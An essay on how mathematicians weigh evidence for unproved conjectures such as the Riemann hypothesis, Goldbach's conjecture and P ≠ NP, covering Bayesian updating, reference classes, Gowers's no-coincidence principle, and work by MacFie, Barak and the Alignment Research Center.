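The Riemann hypothesis went unproved from 1859 until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. In the meantime, experts wrote much more than usual about why they believed it. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... when s is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to the complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros, the function is zero at infinitely many points. The hypothesis states that these points all have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line. Equivalently, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x × ln x.

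The most obvious evidence for the Riemann hypothesis came from calculating zeros. Bombieri, in *The Riemann Hypothesis*, explains how a finite calculation can check the hypothesis up to a given height. An integral gives the total number of zeros up to that height, and since the total is a whole number, a good approximation is enough to find it exactly. On the critical line, a related function takes only real values and has a zero wherever it changes sign. If the number of sign changes equals the total, all the zeros up to that height are on the line. Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, lists the results: 15 zeros in 1903, 1,041 by 1936, 1.5 billion in 1986 and 10^13 in 2004, without exception.

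Number theorists had a particular reason to be cautious about numerical evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. In every table anyone has made, the number of primes up to x is smaller than the standard estimate. J. E. Littlewood nevertheless proved that this inequality eventually fails, and Corfield reports that it seems to do so near 1.4 × 10^316, far beyond any table. A counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis might have been similarly far out of reach.

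In the 1970s the mathematicians Don Zagier and Enrico Bombieri bet two bottles of Bordeaux on the Riemann hypothesis, which Zagier doubted and Bombieri believed. They could not count on a proof or a counterexample in their lifetimes, so they had to agree on something else that would decide the bet. According to Marcus du Sautoy's *The Music of the Primes* (2003), Zagier had worked out that the first few million zeros would probably be on the critical line even if the hypothesis were false, but that 300 million would be a serious test. A team in Amsterdam had stopped at 200 million, but went on to 300 million when they heard about the bet. All of those zeros were on the line, so Zagier paid Bombieri and came to believe the hypothesis.

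In terms of the formula, Zagier had estimated P(B | not-A) before anyone knew whether B was true. His estimate was close to 1 for a few million zeros and much lower for 300 million. Because the threshold was fixed in advance, he could not later call the result unimpressive, and Bombieri could not claim to have won on the first 81 million, which Richard Brent had checked by 1979. The threshold also made it possible to settle the bet, but Bombieri could have won the wine and still been wrong about the hypothesis.

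Andrew Odlyzko ran a harder test. Any counterexample would probably be near an unusually high peak of the zeta function, and the first 1.5 billion zeros do not extend far enough to include such peaks. Odlyzko therefore examined stretches much further up, and Bombieri reports that more than 300 million zeros at heights up to 2 × 10^20 were all on the line. Yet Odlyzko remained agnostic. According to Gowers, he thought that the zeta function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that even the region around zero number 10^20 does not represent what happens much higher. Unlike Zagier, he thought the calculations might well have come out the same way if the hypothesis were false.

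The same calculations also supported the hypothesis indirectly. Hugh Montgomery and Freeman Dyson had conjectured that the gaps between zeros follow the same statistical law as the gaps between the eigenvalues of large random matrices (eigenvalues are numbers that characterise a matrix). The gaps between Odlyzko's zeros fitted this law closely. This is a good example of Pólya's second pattern, because a precise match between two apparently unrelated parts of mathematics is very unlikely to be luck. The match was direct evidence of some deeper connection between zeros and matrices, but it supported the Riemann hypothesis only to the extent that such a connection would force the zeros onto the line.

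Some evidence for the Riemann hypothesis came from theorems. Mathematicians had proved that at least 40% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are on the critical line and that zeros far from it are rare. Gowers argues that the 40% result is stronger evidence than the figure suggests, because a function this natural should have a natural set of zeros, either all on the line or scattered around it more or less at random, and a set mostly but not entirely on the line would be strange. He came to appreciate this after overhearing a colleague, Aled Walker, explain it over lunch.

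Many consequences of the hypothesis and its generalisations also turned out to have proofs that don't use it. Bombieri thought this added considerable weight, and Peter Sarnak made a similar point in a 2012 interview. The weight of each consequence depends on whether it could have failed. Franklin says the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, lends only moderate support because the hypothesis goes so far beyond it. Some consequences lend no support. Erich Hecke showed that a generalised Riemann hypothesis implies a conjecture of Gauss about the growth of certain "class numbers", and in the 1930s Hans Heilbronn completed a proof that the *falsehood* of the generalised hypothesis implies it too. Gauss's conjecture was therefore true either way, which shows that a consequence can be irrelevant in mathematics, a possibility *Bayesian Spectacles* had left as a question.

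Bombieri considered the proved analogues the best evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. Certain equations over finite number systems also have zeta functions. André Weil proved the corresponding hypothesis for curves in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne proved it for equations in any number of variables in the 1970s. It was natural to hope that these theorems and the original hypothesis shared a common reason. But Bombieri also noted that, when he wrote, nobody had proved or refuted the hypothesis for even one function of the original kind. Franklin adds that not all experts found the analogy close, and Gowers notes that some looser analogues are false.

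People have drawn quite different conclusions from much the same evidence. Franklin reported that experts were almost certain of the hypothesis. Gowers gave it at least a 90% chance but stressed that he was no expert. Odlyzko would not have been especially surprised by a counterexample.

### What a large number of successes is worth

The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that checking cases of Goldbach's conjecture does not, and should not, add much to anyone's confidence in it. Computers have verified the conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10^18, but almost all numbers are far bigger, and every number anyone will ever check is, in Baker's word, "minuscule".

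A classical formula of Laplace's points the same way. Suppose the checked cases were like white balls drawn from a bag whose mixture of colours is completely unknown. After m white balls and no black ones, the probability that the next n are also white is

(m + 1) / (m + n + 1).

With 2 × 10^18 even numbers checked, the probability that the next 2 × 10^18 will also pass is only about 1/2. The probability that all the rest will pass is 0, however many have passed. Corfield cites Roger Rosenkrantz, who accepted that instances alone cannot make a universal law probable but thought background knowledge can.

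Mathematicians have a good deal of background knowledge about Goldbach's conjecture. Baker pointed out that tables of *how many* pairs of primes add up to each even number raised their confidence far more than simply checking that each number has at least one pair. There are 2 such pairs for 10, 6 for 100 and 28 for 1,000, and the count tends to grow, though it fluctuates. The small numbers are therefore the most likely to fail, so they are unrepresentative "in the right direction", as Gowers puts it. Even stronger evidence is that the counts agree closely with an estimate that treats the primes as if they were random.

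Franklin concedes that a reason against a conjecture might apply only to huge numbers, but he still counts the checked cases as evidence. Seeing only white swans in Europe gives some support to the claim that all swans are white, though less than it gives to the same claim about European swans. (The general claim is in fact false, since Australia has black swans.) Baker's worry doesn't undermine the modest prediction that the next number anyone checks will also pass.

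A few successes can sometimes do more than billions. Corfield describes how John McKay noticed that a coefficient in a nineteenth-century series called the j-function, 196,884, is one more than 196,883, a number that belongs to the "monster", an enormous symmetry group. A link between the two seemed so improbable that people told McKay he was talking nonsense. But the next coefficients could also be written as sums of the monster's numbers:

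21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1

864,299,970 = 842,609,326 + 21,296,876 + 2 × 196,883 + 2 × 1

After three or four such sums a connection was nearly certain, and Richard Borcherds eventually explained it. Suppose the credence in a connection started at one in a million and each match had one chance in a thousand of occurring by luck. The first match would raise the credence to about 1/1,000, the second to about 1/2 and the third to 0.999. Pierre de Fermat also had a short run of successes when he conjectured that 2^(2^n) + 1 is always prime. It is prime for n from 0 to 4, but for n = 5 it equals 641 × 6,700,417. His run was weaker evidence because it is not very surprising for five small numbers to be prime.

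The best-known argument from survival concerns P and NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most experts think that P ≠ NP. Thousands of problems are "NP-complete", meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for everything in NP. Thousands of others are known to be in P. If even one problem had been found to belong to both groups, P and NP would be equal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gowers quotes, therefore says that P ≠ NP has had thousands of chances to be "falsified by observation" and has survived them all.

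The failure to find a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem is evidence that P ≠ NP, but its strength depends on how independent the chances of finding one were. Suppose that if P = NP, researchers had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a fast algorithm for each of 3,000 NP-complete problems. The probability that they found none would be about 0.05, low enough to raise a credence of 0.30 in P ≠ NP to about 0.90. But the chances are linked, because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. If the algorithm for one were so long and strange that nobody could find it, the same would probably be true for the rest. If that possibility has a probability of one half, the probability of finding no fast algorithm under P = NP rises to about 0.53, and the credence in P ≠ NP rises only to about 0.45.

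Aaronson's most striking example is 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many conditions of the form "x or y or not-z" at once. Random values satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average, and a fast program can reliably do about as well. Johan Håstad proved that if a fast program could guarantee any larger fraction, P would equal NP. An undiscovered fast method would explain why no known program does anything that would make P equal NP, but not why known programs get right up to the 7/8 limit.

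Mathematicians are less sure that factorising large numbers is hard. Factorisation is in NP but probably not NP-complete, and the same goes for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. In 2017 László Babai found an unexpectedly fast method for the network problem. Gowers counts this as a reason to be cautious about assuming that factorisation is hard, which is an example of Pólya's third pattern used as evidence against a conjecture.

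### Whether the strength of evidence is objective

Pólya thought that the patterns fix only the direction in which a credence should move. The size of the change may differ from one expert to another, for reasons neither can put into words. Corfield traces part of this caution to a mistake Pólya made about the discovery of Neptune. The planet was found in 1846 within one degree of where Newton's theory put it, and a random point in the sky has about a 1/13,100 chance of being that close. Pólya reasoned that since the theory implied the prediction, nobody's credence in the theory could have been higher than 1/13,100. That was absurd for such a well-established theory, so he gave up on numbers. The physicist E. T. Jaynes spotted the mistake: anyone who already trusted Newton's theory would have expected the planet to be there. The 13,100 measures how strongly the discovery favours Newton's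 theory over the hypothesis that there is another planet that could be anywhere in the sky.

Corfield is open to using numbers where they are available but doesn't insist on them. He first drops the assumption of logical omniscience, because a logically omniscient person wouldn't need Pólya's patterns. Like Hacking, he requires a person to be at least as confident of B as of A only once they know that A implies B. This lets him explain decisions that mathematicians actually make. Before anyone had proved that the circle can't be squared, the French Academy refused to read papers by unknown authors who claimed to have squared it. The probability that such a paper was right was the probability that a construction existed times the probability that, if it did, the author had found it. If these were 1/100 and 1/1,000, only one paper in 100,000 would be worth reading, and the Academy could see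 that very few were without knowing the exact figures.

He also uses the formula to show why checking zeros gave diminishing returns. Let p be the proportion of all zeros that lie on the line. The credence in the Riemann hypothesis is the credence that p = 1, multiplied by the credence that there are no exceptions given that p = 1. Billions of successes can bring the first factor close to 1, but they raise the second much less, since a rare exception would not change the proportion. The second factor depends on how often patterns of this kind have broken down in other cases, which is why Littlewood's theorem worried people.

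Franklin goes further than Corfield or Pólya by holding that evidence supports a conjecture to a fixed degree, as a matter of strict logic, just as axioms imply a theorem. The degree need not be a number anyone can calculate. A mathematician can be right or wrong about whether the evidence makes a conjecture likely, as a jury can be right or wrong about whether the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

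If the axioms already imply the conjecture, how can other evidence support it only partly? Franklin answers that two statements can stand in several logical relations at once. Before the Greeks had a proof, people could measure many triangles with equal sides, find that their angles were equal too, and conclude that the next one would be the same. The later proof gave a second reason to believe the conclusion without weakening the first. Franklin also argues that since induction works on the digits of π, which could not have been different, its validity can't depend on nature happening to be uniform.

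I find the first answer convincing, and it shows that partial support for a theorem is not a contradiction in terms. It does not show that the support has one correct strength. Bombieri and Odlyzko both knew the evidence about the zeros extremely well. On Franklin's view, either they had different background knowledge or at least one of them misjudged a logical relation. He offers no method for finding out which, and says only that the answer is intuitively clear in some cases.

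### Starting credences

Bayes's theorem can't settle the matter either, because, as Gowers points out, it has probabilities on both sides of the equals sign. If a consequence B of a conjecture A would have probability 0.05 were A false, verifying B raises a credence in A of 0.30 to 0.90. It raises a credence of 0.01 only to 0.17, and no evidence can raise a credence of 0. If the starting credence came from earlier evidence, that earlier update needed a starting credence too. The estimate of P(B | not-A) also needs a source, and the beginner and the number theorist disagreed about this estimate, as did Zagier and Odlyzko.

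The same dependence can be hard to see in a result that looks precise. Franklin cites Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who calculated that the first 100 million digits of π are 1.86 × 10^30 times more likely if all ten digits are equally frequent in the long run than if they are not. To get this figure, they had to decide how probable each possible set of unequal frequencies was. The same digits don't favor equal frequency over the rival hypothesis that the digits look random up to place 10^20 and then contain no more sevens. Everybody finds that hypothesis silly, but for reasons that aren't in the formula.

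Mathematicians also rarely state numerical probabilities. They say "probably" or "almost certainly", which is why Gowers calls their reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian". Words are enough for Pólya's patterns as long as all the evidence points the same way. When it conflicts, as Deligne's theorem and Odlyzko's warning did, knowing which way each piece points is not enough to determine how confident to be. Gowers tries to address part of this problem with a separate account of what a credence in a mathematical statement refers to.

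### Beliefs as a network

Pólya's patterns also consider only two or three statements at a time. Corfield reports that the computer scientist Judea Pearl thought this led to mistakes. Rain makes the grass wet, but seeing wet grass beside a running sprinkler is no reason to think that it has rained. Corfield gives a mathematical version. Any number divisible by 4 is even. If I learn that an unknown number is even by learning that it is either 2 or 6, I have verified a consequence of its being divisible by 4, but I also know that it is not divisible by 4.

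Overlapping evidence causes a similar problem. Two independent discoveries that each had probability 0.05 if A were false would raise a credence of 0.30 in A to 0.994. If the second discovery merely repeated the first, the credence should rise only to 0.90. For the Riemann hypothesis, Odlyzko's calculations provided both the checks of high zeros and the match with random matrices, so treating these as completely separate would have been wrong.

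*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, by Asvin G., proposes that a mathematician maintains a network of confidences in statements linked by logical implication. A change in confidence in one statement affects confidence both in the statements it implies and in those that imply it. For example, proving a consequence of a conjecture raises confidence in the conjecture, and disproving one lowers it. The mathematician looks for side questions whose answers would most shift confidence in the main conjecture, tries to answer them, updates the network and repeats. If confidence in the conjecture drops far enough, the mathematician starts trying to prove the opposite.

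This adds an account of which evidence to look for, which Pólya's patterns lack. Asvin G. illustrates it with a chessboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corners, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the other 62 squares. Each failed attempt is extremely weak evidence that they can't, because so many arrangements remain untried. But every domino covers one black and one white square. The two missing corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of one colour remain and 32 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover them all. The most informative step was finding a new way to describe the board, by colour, and a network that contains only statements about placing dominoes can't represent that step.

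An argument with 100 independent steps, each 99% reliable, has only about a 37% chance of being sound. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) models proofs as networks in which many paths connect the same claims, and finds that confidence can jump to near certainty as the network grows. Doubt can spread just as suddenly, unless the proof consists of tightly connected modules. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) uses Bayes's theorem to explain why mathematicians trust a result more when several lines of reasoning lead to it.

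Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, also represent mathematics as a network, in which each link joins a group of premises to what follows from them. They want to design programs that discover mathematics, so they are interested in where conjectures come from. One way to form a conjecture is to apply a rule that is invalid but often useful, such as conjecturing that B implies A after proving that A implies B. Another is to collect varied examples and look for a property they all share. In the right contexts, these methods produce conjectures that are much more likely to be true than statements picked at random. The success rate of the method that produced a conjecture could therefore help set a starting credence in it, although Barkeshli and colleagues don't assign credences this way.

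Asvin G. puts confidences into the network but leaves open exactly how they should change. Pearl's networks have precise rules for this. The rules require a starting probability for every statement that has no arrow leading into it, and a table showing how every remaining statement depends on its neighbours. A network keeps a mathematician from counting the same evidence twice, but it requires many more of the numbers that Bayes's theorem does not supply.

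## What the probability of an unproved statement refers to

Bayes's theorem needs starting credences, and it is hard to say where these should come from without knowing what they measure. Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, so its probability can't be how often it turns out true in repeated trials.

Gowers answers this worry with the example of a coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand. The coin has already landed, but it still makes sense to give heads a probability of 1/2, even if the person who tossed it has peeked. The probability refers to tosses of this kind, and the speaker knows nothing that distinguishes this toss from the others. Gowers thinks many credences about mathematics work in a similar way.

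### A number with a 7% chance of being prime

About 7% of the whole numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so a random number from that range has about a 7% chance of being prime. Gowers then defines a specific number n by adding 1,000,000 to the five-digit number formed by digits 201 to 205 of 2^1200. Although n is not random, he still gives it a 7% chance of being prime before working it out. The digits turn out to be 06441, and 1,006,441 is prime.

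It would be odd to conclude that he should have said 100%, because his recipe was arbitrary. He could have started at the 130th digit, or used digits 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 of √2, and he would expect about 7% of such recipes to produce a prime. These recipes form a reference class, the set of similar cases whose frequencies a person uses to judge a single case. Some recipes don't belong in it. The last five digits of 2^1200 form an even number, which can't be prime. Five consecutive digits of 1/7 = 0.142857142857... can give only six different numbers, because the digits repeat.

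The right class changes as a person learns more. Someone who sees that n ends in 1 should compare it only with numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, of which about 18% are prime. The digits of n add up to 16, so it is not divisible by 3, which raises the figure to about 27%. Each further division narrows the class, until the person has ruled out every possible factor and the credence is 1. So 7% was a good credence for someone who had not tried any divisions, just as 1/46 was for 2^67 − 1.

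### Reasons for a coincidence

It is less clear what to compare the famous conjectures with, because nobody produced them by an arbitrary recipe. Mathematicians are almost certain that π is normal, meaning that every digit and group of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. Yet when Gowers wrote, nobody could even prove that π's digits aren't all 0s and 1s from some point on.

Gowers describes how a student's view of π might develop. The first decimal expansions the student meets, such as those of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/7, all stop or repeat, so the student might expect π to do the same. Later the student learns that numbers like √2 and e have expansions with no visible pattern, and expects the same of π. Both times the student treats π as a typical member of a class of numbers, but the two classes lead to opposite conclusions.

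According to Gowers's no-coincidence principle, an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens only for a reason. If the digit 7 stopped appearing in π after some point, that would be such a coincidence, so there would have to be a reason for it. The credence that π is normal is then best understood as a credence that there is no reason for its digits to be biased.

Mathematicians have evidence about this. They had computed 62.8 trillion digits of π without finding a bias, so any bias would have to start extremely late. Decimal expansions depend on the number 10, which seems to have nothing to do with π, and nobody has found an argument for such a bias in any comparable number. Gowers also suggests that the greater a coincidence is, the easier it tends to be to explain, an idea he first heard in some form from Don Zagier. Someone would probably have found an explanation by now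 for something as extreme as a last 7 in the digits of π.

The principle doesn't quite cover P = NP, which would be astonishing but is not obviously a coincidence with a probability attached. If P = NP, the fact that people can multiply quickly would be enough to guarantee that they can factorise quickly. Gowers compares this with looking for his telephone: he will recognise it easily when he sees it, but that doesn't make it easy to find. He therefore widens the principle to apparent miracles of every kind and calls the result the no-miracle principle. His argument for a statement S then has two steps:

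1. If S were false, a miracle would have to occur, and it would need an explanation.
2. There is probably no explanation of the kind it would need.

One objection is that this replaces one credence about a fixed fact with another, because an explanation either exists or doesn't. Gowers replies by returning to the reference class. He compares the miracle with other possible miracles of the same sort, and takes "probably no explanation" to mean that few of them have one.

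This helps estimate the probability that a conjecture would pass its tests even if it were false, which Bayes's theorem does not supply. Suppose a person knows only that Goldbach's conjecture holds up to 10^10. If it is false, something must explain why it holds for so long and then fails, and other parts of mathematics contain some notable explanations of that form. Suppose the person then learns that large even numbers are sums of two primes in a great many ways. An explanation would now have to include what Gowers calls a "conspiracy", in which, for one enormous number n, n − p is never prime when p is prime. The tables show no sign of that, so the conjecture's successes are much harder to explain if it is false.

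### Twelve nines

Gowers's most instructive example is

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925...

This is within a million-millionth of a whole number. If expressions like this landed evenly between whole numbers, the chance of one being so close would be about 2 in a million million. But there is a reason. Number theorists can write e^(π√163) as a series that starts with 640,320³ + 744, which is a whole number, and continues with extremely small terms. The largest of these is 196,884 divided by e^(π√163) itself, and it accounts for the gap. (This 196,884 is the coefficient of the j-function that McKay connected with the monster.)

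The example supports the no-coincidence principle, but it also shows that a pattern can have a reason and still end. Someone who stopped calculating after twelve 9s would naturally have concluded that the number was whole. Gowers thinks it is safer to believe that π is normal, because a bias in its digits would have to begin after trillions of patternless ones, and he finds it much harder to imagine a reason for that.

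Someone who didn't know the theory would have said that e^(π√163) was almost certainly not this close to a whole number. Gowers calls this judgement perfectly reasonable, though mistaken. But it would not have been reasonable to put the chance at 2 in a million million, which allows only for luck. If one in every million such expressions is nearly whole for some reason, the credence should be about one in a million, and almost all of it is credence that such a reason exists.

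For some other numbers, there are reasons to expect a nearly whole value. If φ is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, then φ^100/√5 is extremely close to the 100th Fibonacci number. A person who knows this will correctly suspect that (√2 + 1)^30 is also nearly whole. Likewise, a number theorist knows that 163 is the largest of nine numbers for which a certain kind of arithmetic has unique factorisation. They should therefore take the possibility that e^(π√163) is nearly whole more seriously than a beginner would. So two people can have very different credences in the same statement without either reasoning badly.

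### Statements made to fit the evidence

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green up to a certain date, say the start of 2050, and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Nobody expects emeralds to turn blue in 2050, but it is hard to explain why the evidence supports the "green" claim and not the "grue" one.

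Gowers constructs a similar rival to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but every other even number above 2 is. All the numerical evidence for Goldbach's conjecture fits this rival too. Gowers answers that the rival can be false without a miracle. If the primes go on behaving as they always have, 2^1,000,000,000 will be a sum of two primes in an enormous number of ways. The numerical evidence supports Goldbach's conjecture over the rival because it suggests that there is no reason for a miracle.

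For this answer to work, Gowers needs a definition of "miracle" that a clever opponent can't manipulate. He proposes that a miracle is an event that is very simple to describe and that the person's earlier expectations made very unlikely. The six digits of π that start at the 20th decimal place are 626433. Nobody finds this surprising, although it had a chance of one in a million, because every other outcome had the same chance. 000000 would have been surprising because it is easy to describe. π has six 9s in a row within its first thousand digits. The chance of a run of six equal digits somewhere in a stretch that long is about 1%, and Gowers considers the run surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation.

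He suggests that a simple or natural description is one with as few arbitrary constants as possible. He illustrates this with the kind of puzzle that Copycat, a 1980s computer program, tried to solve. If abc changes to abd, what should abbcccdddd change to? One could replace the third letter by d and get abdcccdddd, but that relies on an arbitrary position and an arbitrary letter. The most satisfying answer is abbccceeeee. The original string has one a, two b's, three c's and four d's, so the next group in the series, five e's, replaces the d's.

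The rival to Goldbach's conjecture is unnatural by this test, because 2^1,000,000,000 has no special connection with primes. The Riemann hypothesis also contains a constant, the 1/2 that gives the position of the critical line, but it is not arbitrary, because the zeros have a symmetry that exchanges s and 1 − s. The line at 1/2 is the only vertical line that this symmetry maps to itself.

What seems natural also depends on what a person knows. Suppose someone marks points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line and counts the regions inside. If no three lines cross at one point, the counts for one to five points are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and almost everyone expects 32 next. But someone who knows the short proof that n points never give more than n⁴ regions can rule out repeated doubling, which would exceed this limit at 18 points. The simplest formula left is the degree-4 polynomial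 through the five known values, which correctly gives 31 regions for six points and 57 for seven.

Gowers puts numbers on this example. From experience with similar problems, he would give a 75% chance that the counts follow a neat formula, which would have to be this polynomial. If they don't, he estimates a chance of about 1/6 that the sixth count is 31 anyway. Seeing 31 therefore raises the credence in the formula to

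0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 1/6) = 18/19.

The 75% comes from a reference class of counting problems, which shows how his account can provide a starting credence. But he did not work out his figure of at least 90% for the Riemann hypothesis this way, and nobody has a list of possible miracles that records how many have explanations.

Gowers concedes that he has not fully solved Goodman's problem, because he has no definition of "miracle" or "nice formula" that avoids it. Counting constants doesn't solve it either, because, as Goodman pointed out, people who grew up with "grue" and a matching word for "blue until 2050, then green" would need to mention a date to define "green".

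He also gives no justification for the no-miracle principle beyond its agreement with long experience, and he finds it "rather mysterious" that patterns in mathematics so often have explanations. That experience may be a biased sample. Mathematicians usually become certain that a surprising general statement is true by proving it, and a proof often supplies a reason. If some surprising statements were true for no reason, mathematicians would hardly ever become certain of them. Philosophers rely on a similar premise, that striking facts call for explanation, when they argue about why the universe seems fine-tuned for life. Baras (2020) calls this premise the "striking principle" and argues against it.

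### Bets on a whole class of statements

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, defines a credence in a mathematical statement as a number that encodes the odds at which a person would accept a bet on it. Gowers mentions bets only as a way to get mathematicians to turn words like "probably" into rough numbers.

MacFie defines credences by bets and then asks which bets are good. He thinks this question has no useful answer for a single statement, because the best price is always 0 or 1 and a program could have the right one written into it. He therefore judges rules that assign a credence to every statement in a class, given how often each statement comes up and how much computing the rule may do. The best rule has the lowest average penalty. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a person expects to minimise it by reporting their actual credence.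 One example is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value.

Here are some rules for judging whether a number in Gowers's range is prime, with every number equally likely to come up.

| Rule | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Always 0.07 | 0.067 |
| 0 if divisible by 2 or 5, otherwise 0.18 | 0.059 |
| 0 if divisible by 2, 3 or 5, otherwise 0.27 | 0.053 |
| Full test for factors | 0 |

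For 1,006,441 alone, a credence of 0.50 would have received a smaller penalty than 0.07. But Gowers's 7% was right in the precise sense that assigning 0.07 is the best rule for someone who does no divisions. Better rules become available as the person does more work.

MacFie also considers whether a rule could be safe from traders with limited computing power, as a logical inductor is. He cites a result by Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma about problems like 3-SAT. If P ≠ NP and a polynomial-time rule sets the prices, a polynomial-time trader can make at least a fixed profit on problems of infinitely many sizes. Logical inductors avoid such losses only because they use more computing time than the traders they face.

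The weak point of MacFie's theory is the choice of class. Kurt Gödel once suggested that people could estimate the probability that, for every n, there is a digit other than 0 between the nth and n²th digits of π. He thought this probability approached 1 as they checked more cases. The logician George Boolos wondered how anyone would calculate it, and asked after how many cases it would exceed 0.999. Under MacFie's theory, his question has no answer until someone decides which class the statement belongs to, and mathematicians may decide differently. A bet on a statement that the axioms leave undecided has no outcome, so MacFie restricts the theory to problems that a program can settle. Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from about the year 2100 showing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. MacFie expects some subjectivity to remain even in a result of that kind.

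### What a limited observer can infer

In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, Barak defines probabilities as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power, and asks what such an observer can infer. His definition does not involve bets.

His example is a network of points in which lines connect some of the pairs. The network has a single largest "clique", a set of points that are all connected to one another. The observer knows the clique's size but not which points are in it. What is the probability that point 17 is in the clique? The network determines whether it is, but finding the clique may take far longer than the observer has.

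Suppose there are 10,000 points and the clique has 91. With no other information, the observer's credence that point 17 is in the clique should be 91/10,000, or about 0.009. If point 17 has fewer than 90 connections, it can't be in the clique, and the credence drops to 0. A high number of connections is evidence that it is in the clique. In a network that is random apart from the clique, an ordinary point has about 5,000 connections, while a point in the clique has about 5,045, because it is connected to all 90 other members rather than about half of them. If point 17 has 5,100 connections, a count about four times as likely for a point in the clique as for an ordinary point, the credence rises to about 0.036. The observer could get better credences by also counting triangles and larger shapes, but this takes more work.

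In place of immunity to losing bets, Barak requires four things of these credences:

- Averaged over all the networks the observer might have met, they match the true frequencies. This is a form of calibration.
- They obey certain quick rules of inference. If points 17 and 27 have no line between them, for example, the credence that both are in the clique is 0.
- The estimate for a sum of two quantities is the sum of the estimates.
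- A program can compute them efficiently.

A bookmaker could ask the observer for odds to find out these numbers, but nothing in the definition depends on the answer.

The unicorns in Barak's title are cliques that don't exist. Suppose the observer is told that a network contains a clique of that size, when in fact it is purely random and has none. A quick inspection won't expose the lie, so the observer will still have a credence that point 17 belongs to the clique. Barak compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. He and five colleagues used such credences to prove that Sum of Squares, a powerful family of algorithms, can't reliably tell the two kinds of network apart. These credences are therefore useful in mathematics even when the clique doesn't exist. But they depend on which rules of inference the observer uses, and Barak believes that the full theory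 has yet to be discovered.

MacFie and Barak explain the 7% better than they explain confidence in Goldbach's conjecture. Both accounts depend on how often different cases come up, which is clear for numbers in a range or for random networks, but not for a single famous conjecture. Gowers offers a class that the conjecture belongs to, but nobody can count its members. His attention to reasons also helps in cases like e^(π√163), where an observer who could find no pattern and treated the digits as random would have been far too confident.

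### Coincidences in circuits

The no-coincidence principle is too vague to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, proposes a precise version for one narrow setting. The Center, which researches AI safety, formulated this conjecture in 2023 because its plan for explaining the behaviour of neural networks assumes that surprising mathematical structure always has an explanation.

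Reversible circuits turn a string of bits into another string of the same length, with different inputs always producing different outputs. A circuit on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The probability that none do, and the circuit therefore has P, is about e^(−1,024), or less than 1 in 10^444. For general n it is about e^(−2^n).

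Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. Neyman conjectures that there is always a reason, and that it is always short. More exactly, there is a fast program, the checker, that reads a circuit together with a piece of advice and then accepts or rejects it, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some short piece of advice makes the checker accept;
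- for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

"Fast" and "short" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. The advice serves as the reason, and it need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible structure. This leaves far fewer combinations to consider and raises the chance of P to about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits will have P for no further reason, so the checker must accept them on this evidence alone, even though it will also accept circuits of the same type that lack P.

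An earlier version of the conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 for every input. It failed because a checker could try a few random inputs and accept if it saw only 1s, without any insight into the circuit. If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, for example, that every 3-SAT problem without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Like most experts, Neyman and his colleagues believe this is false. Their checker has an easier task because it can reject a typical random circuit for showing no relevant structure.

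In the discussion of the post, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. In its favour, Neyman reported experiments with small circuits chosen at random from those that have P, where the structure responsible for P was obvious at a glance.

One critic pointed out that some patterns break only at enormous numbers and some truths have only astronomically long proofs, so it would itself be a coincidence if the two never occurred together. The Center answered that a reason need not be a proof. For example, among the primes up to a given number, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Number theorists understood why, but in 2025 they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

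The critic also argued that most facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. Hilton, a colleague of Neyman's, replied that the principle allows for many such facts. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 programs, so something with a 1% chance should happen in about ten of them, and none of the ten needs a reason. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too improbable to expect even once among the available cases. This makes Gowers's requirement that a miracle have a simple description more exact, because it compares the length of the description with the improbability of the event.

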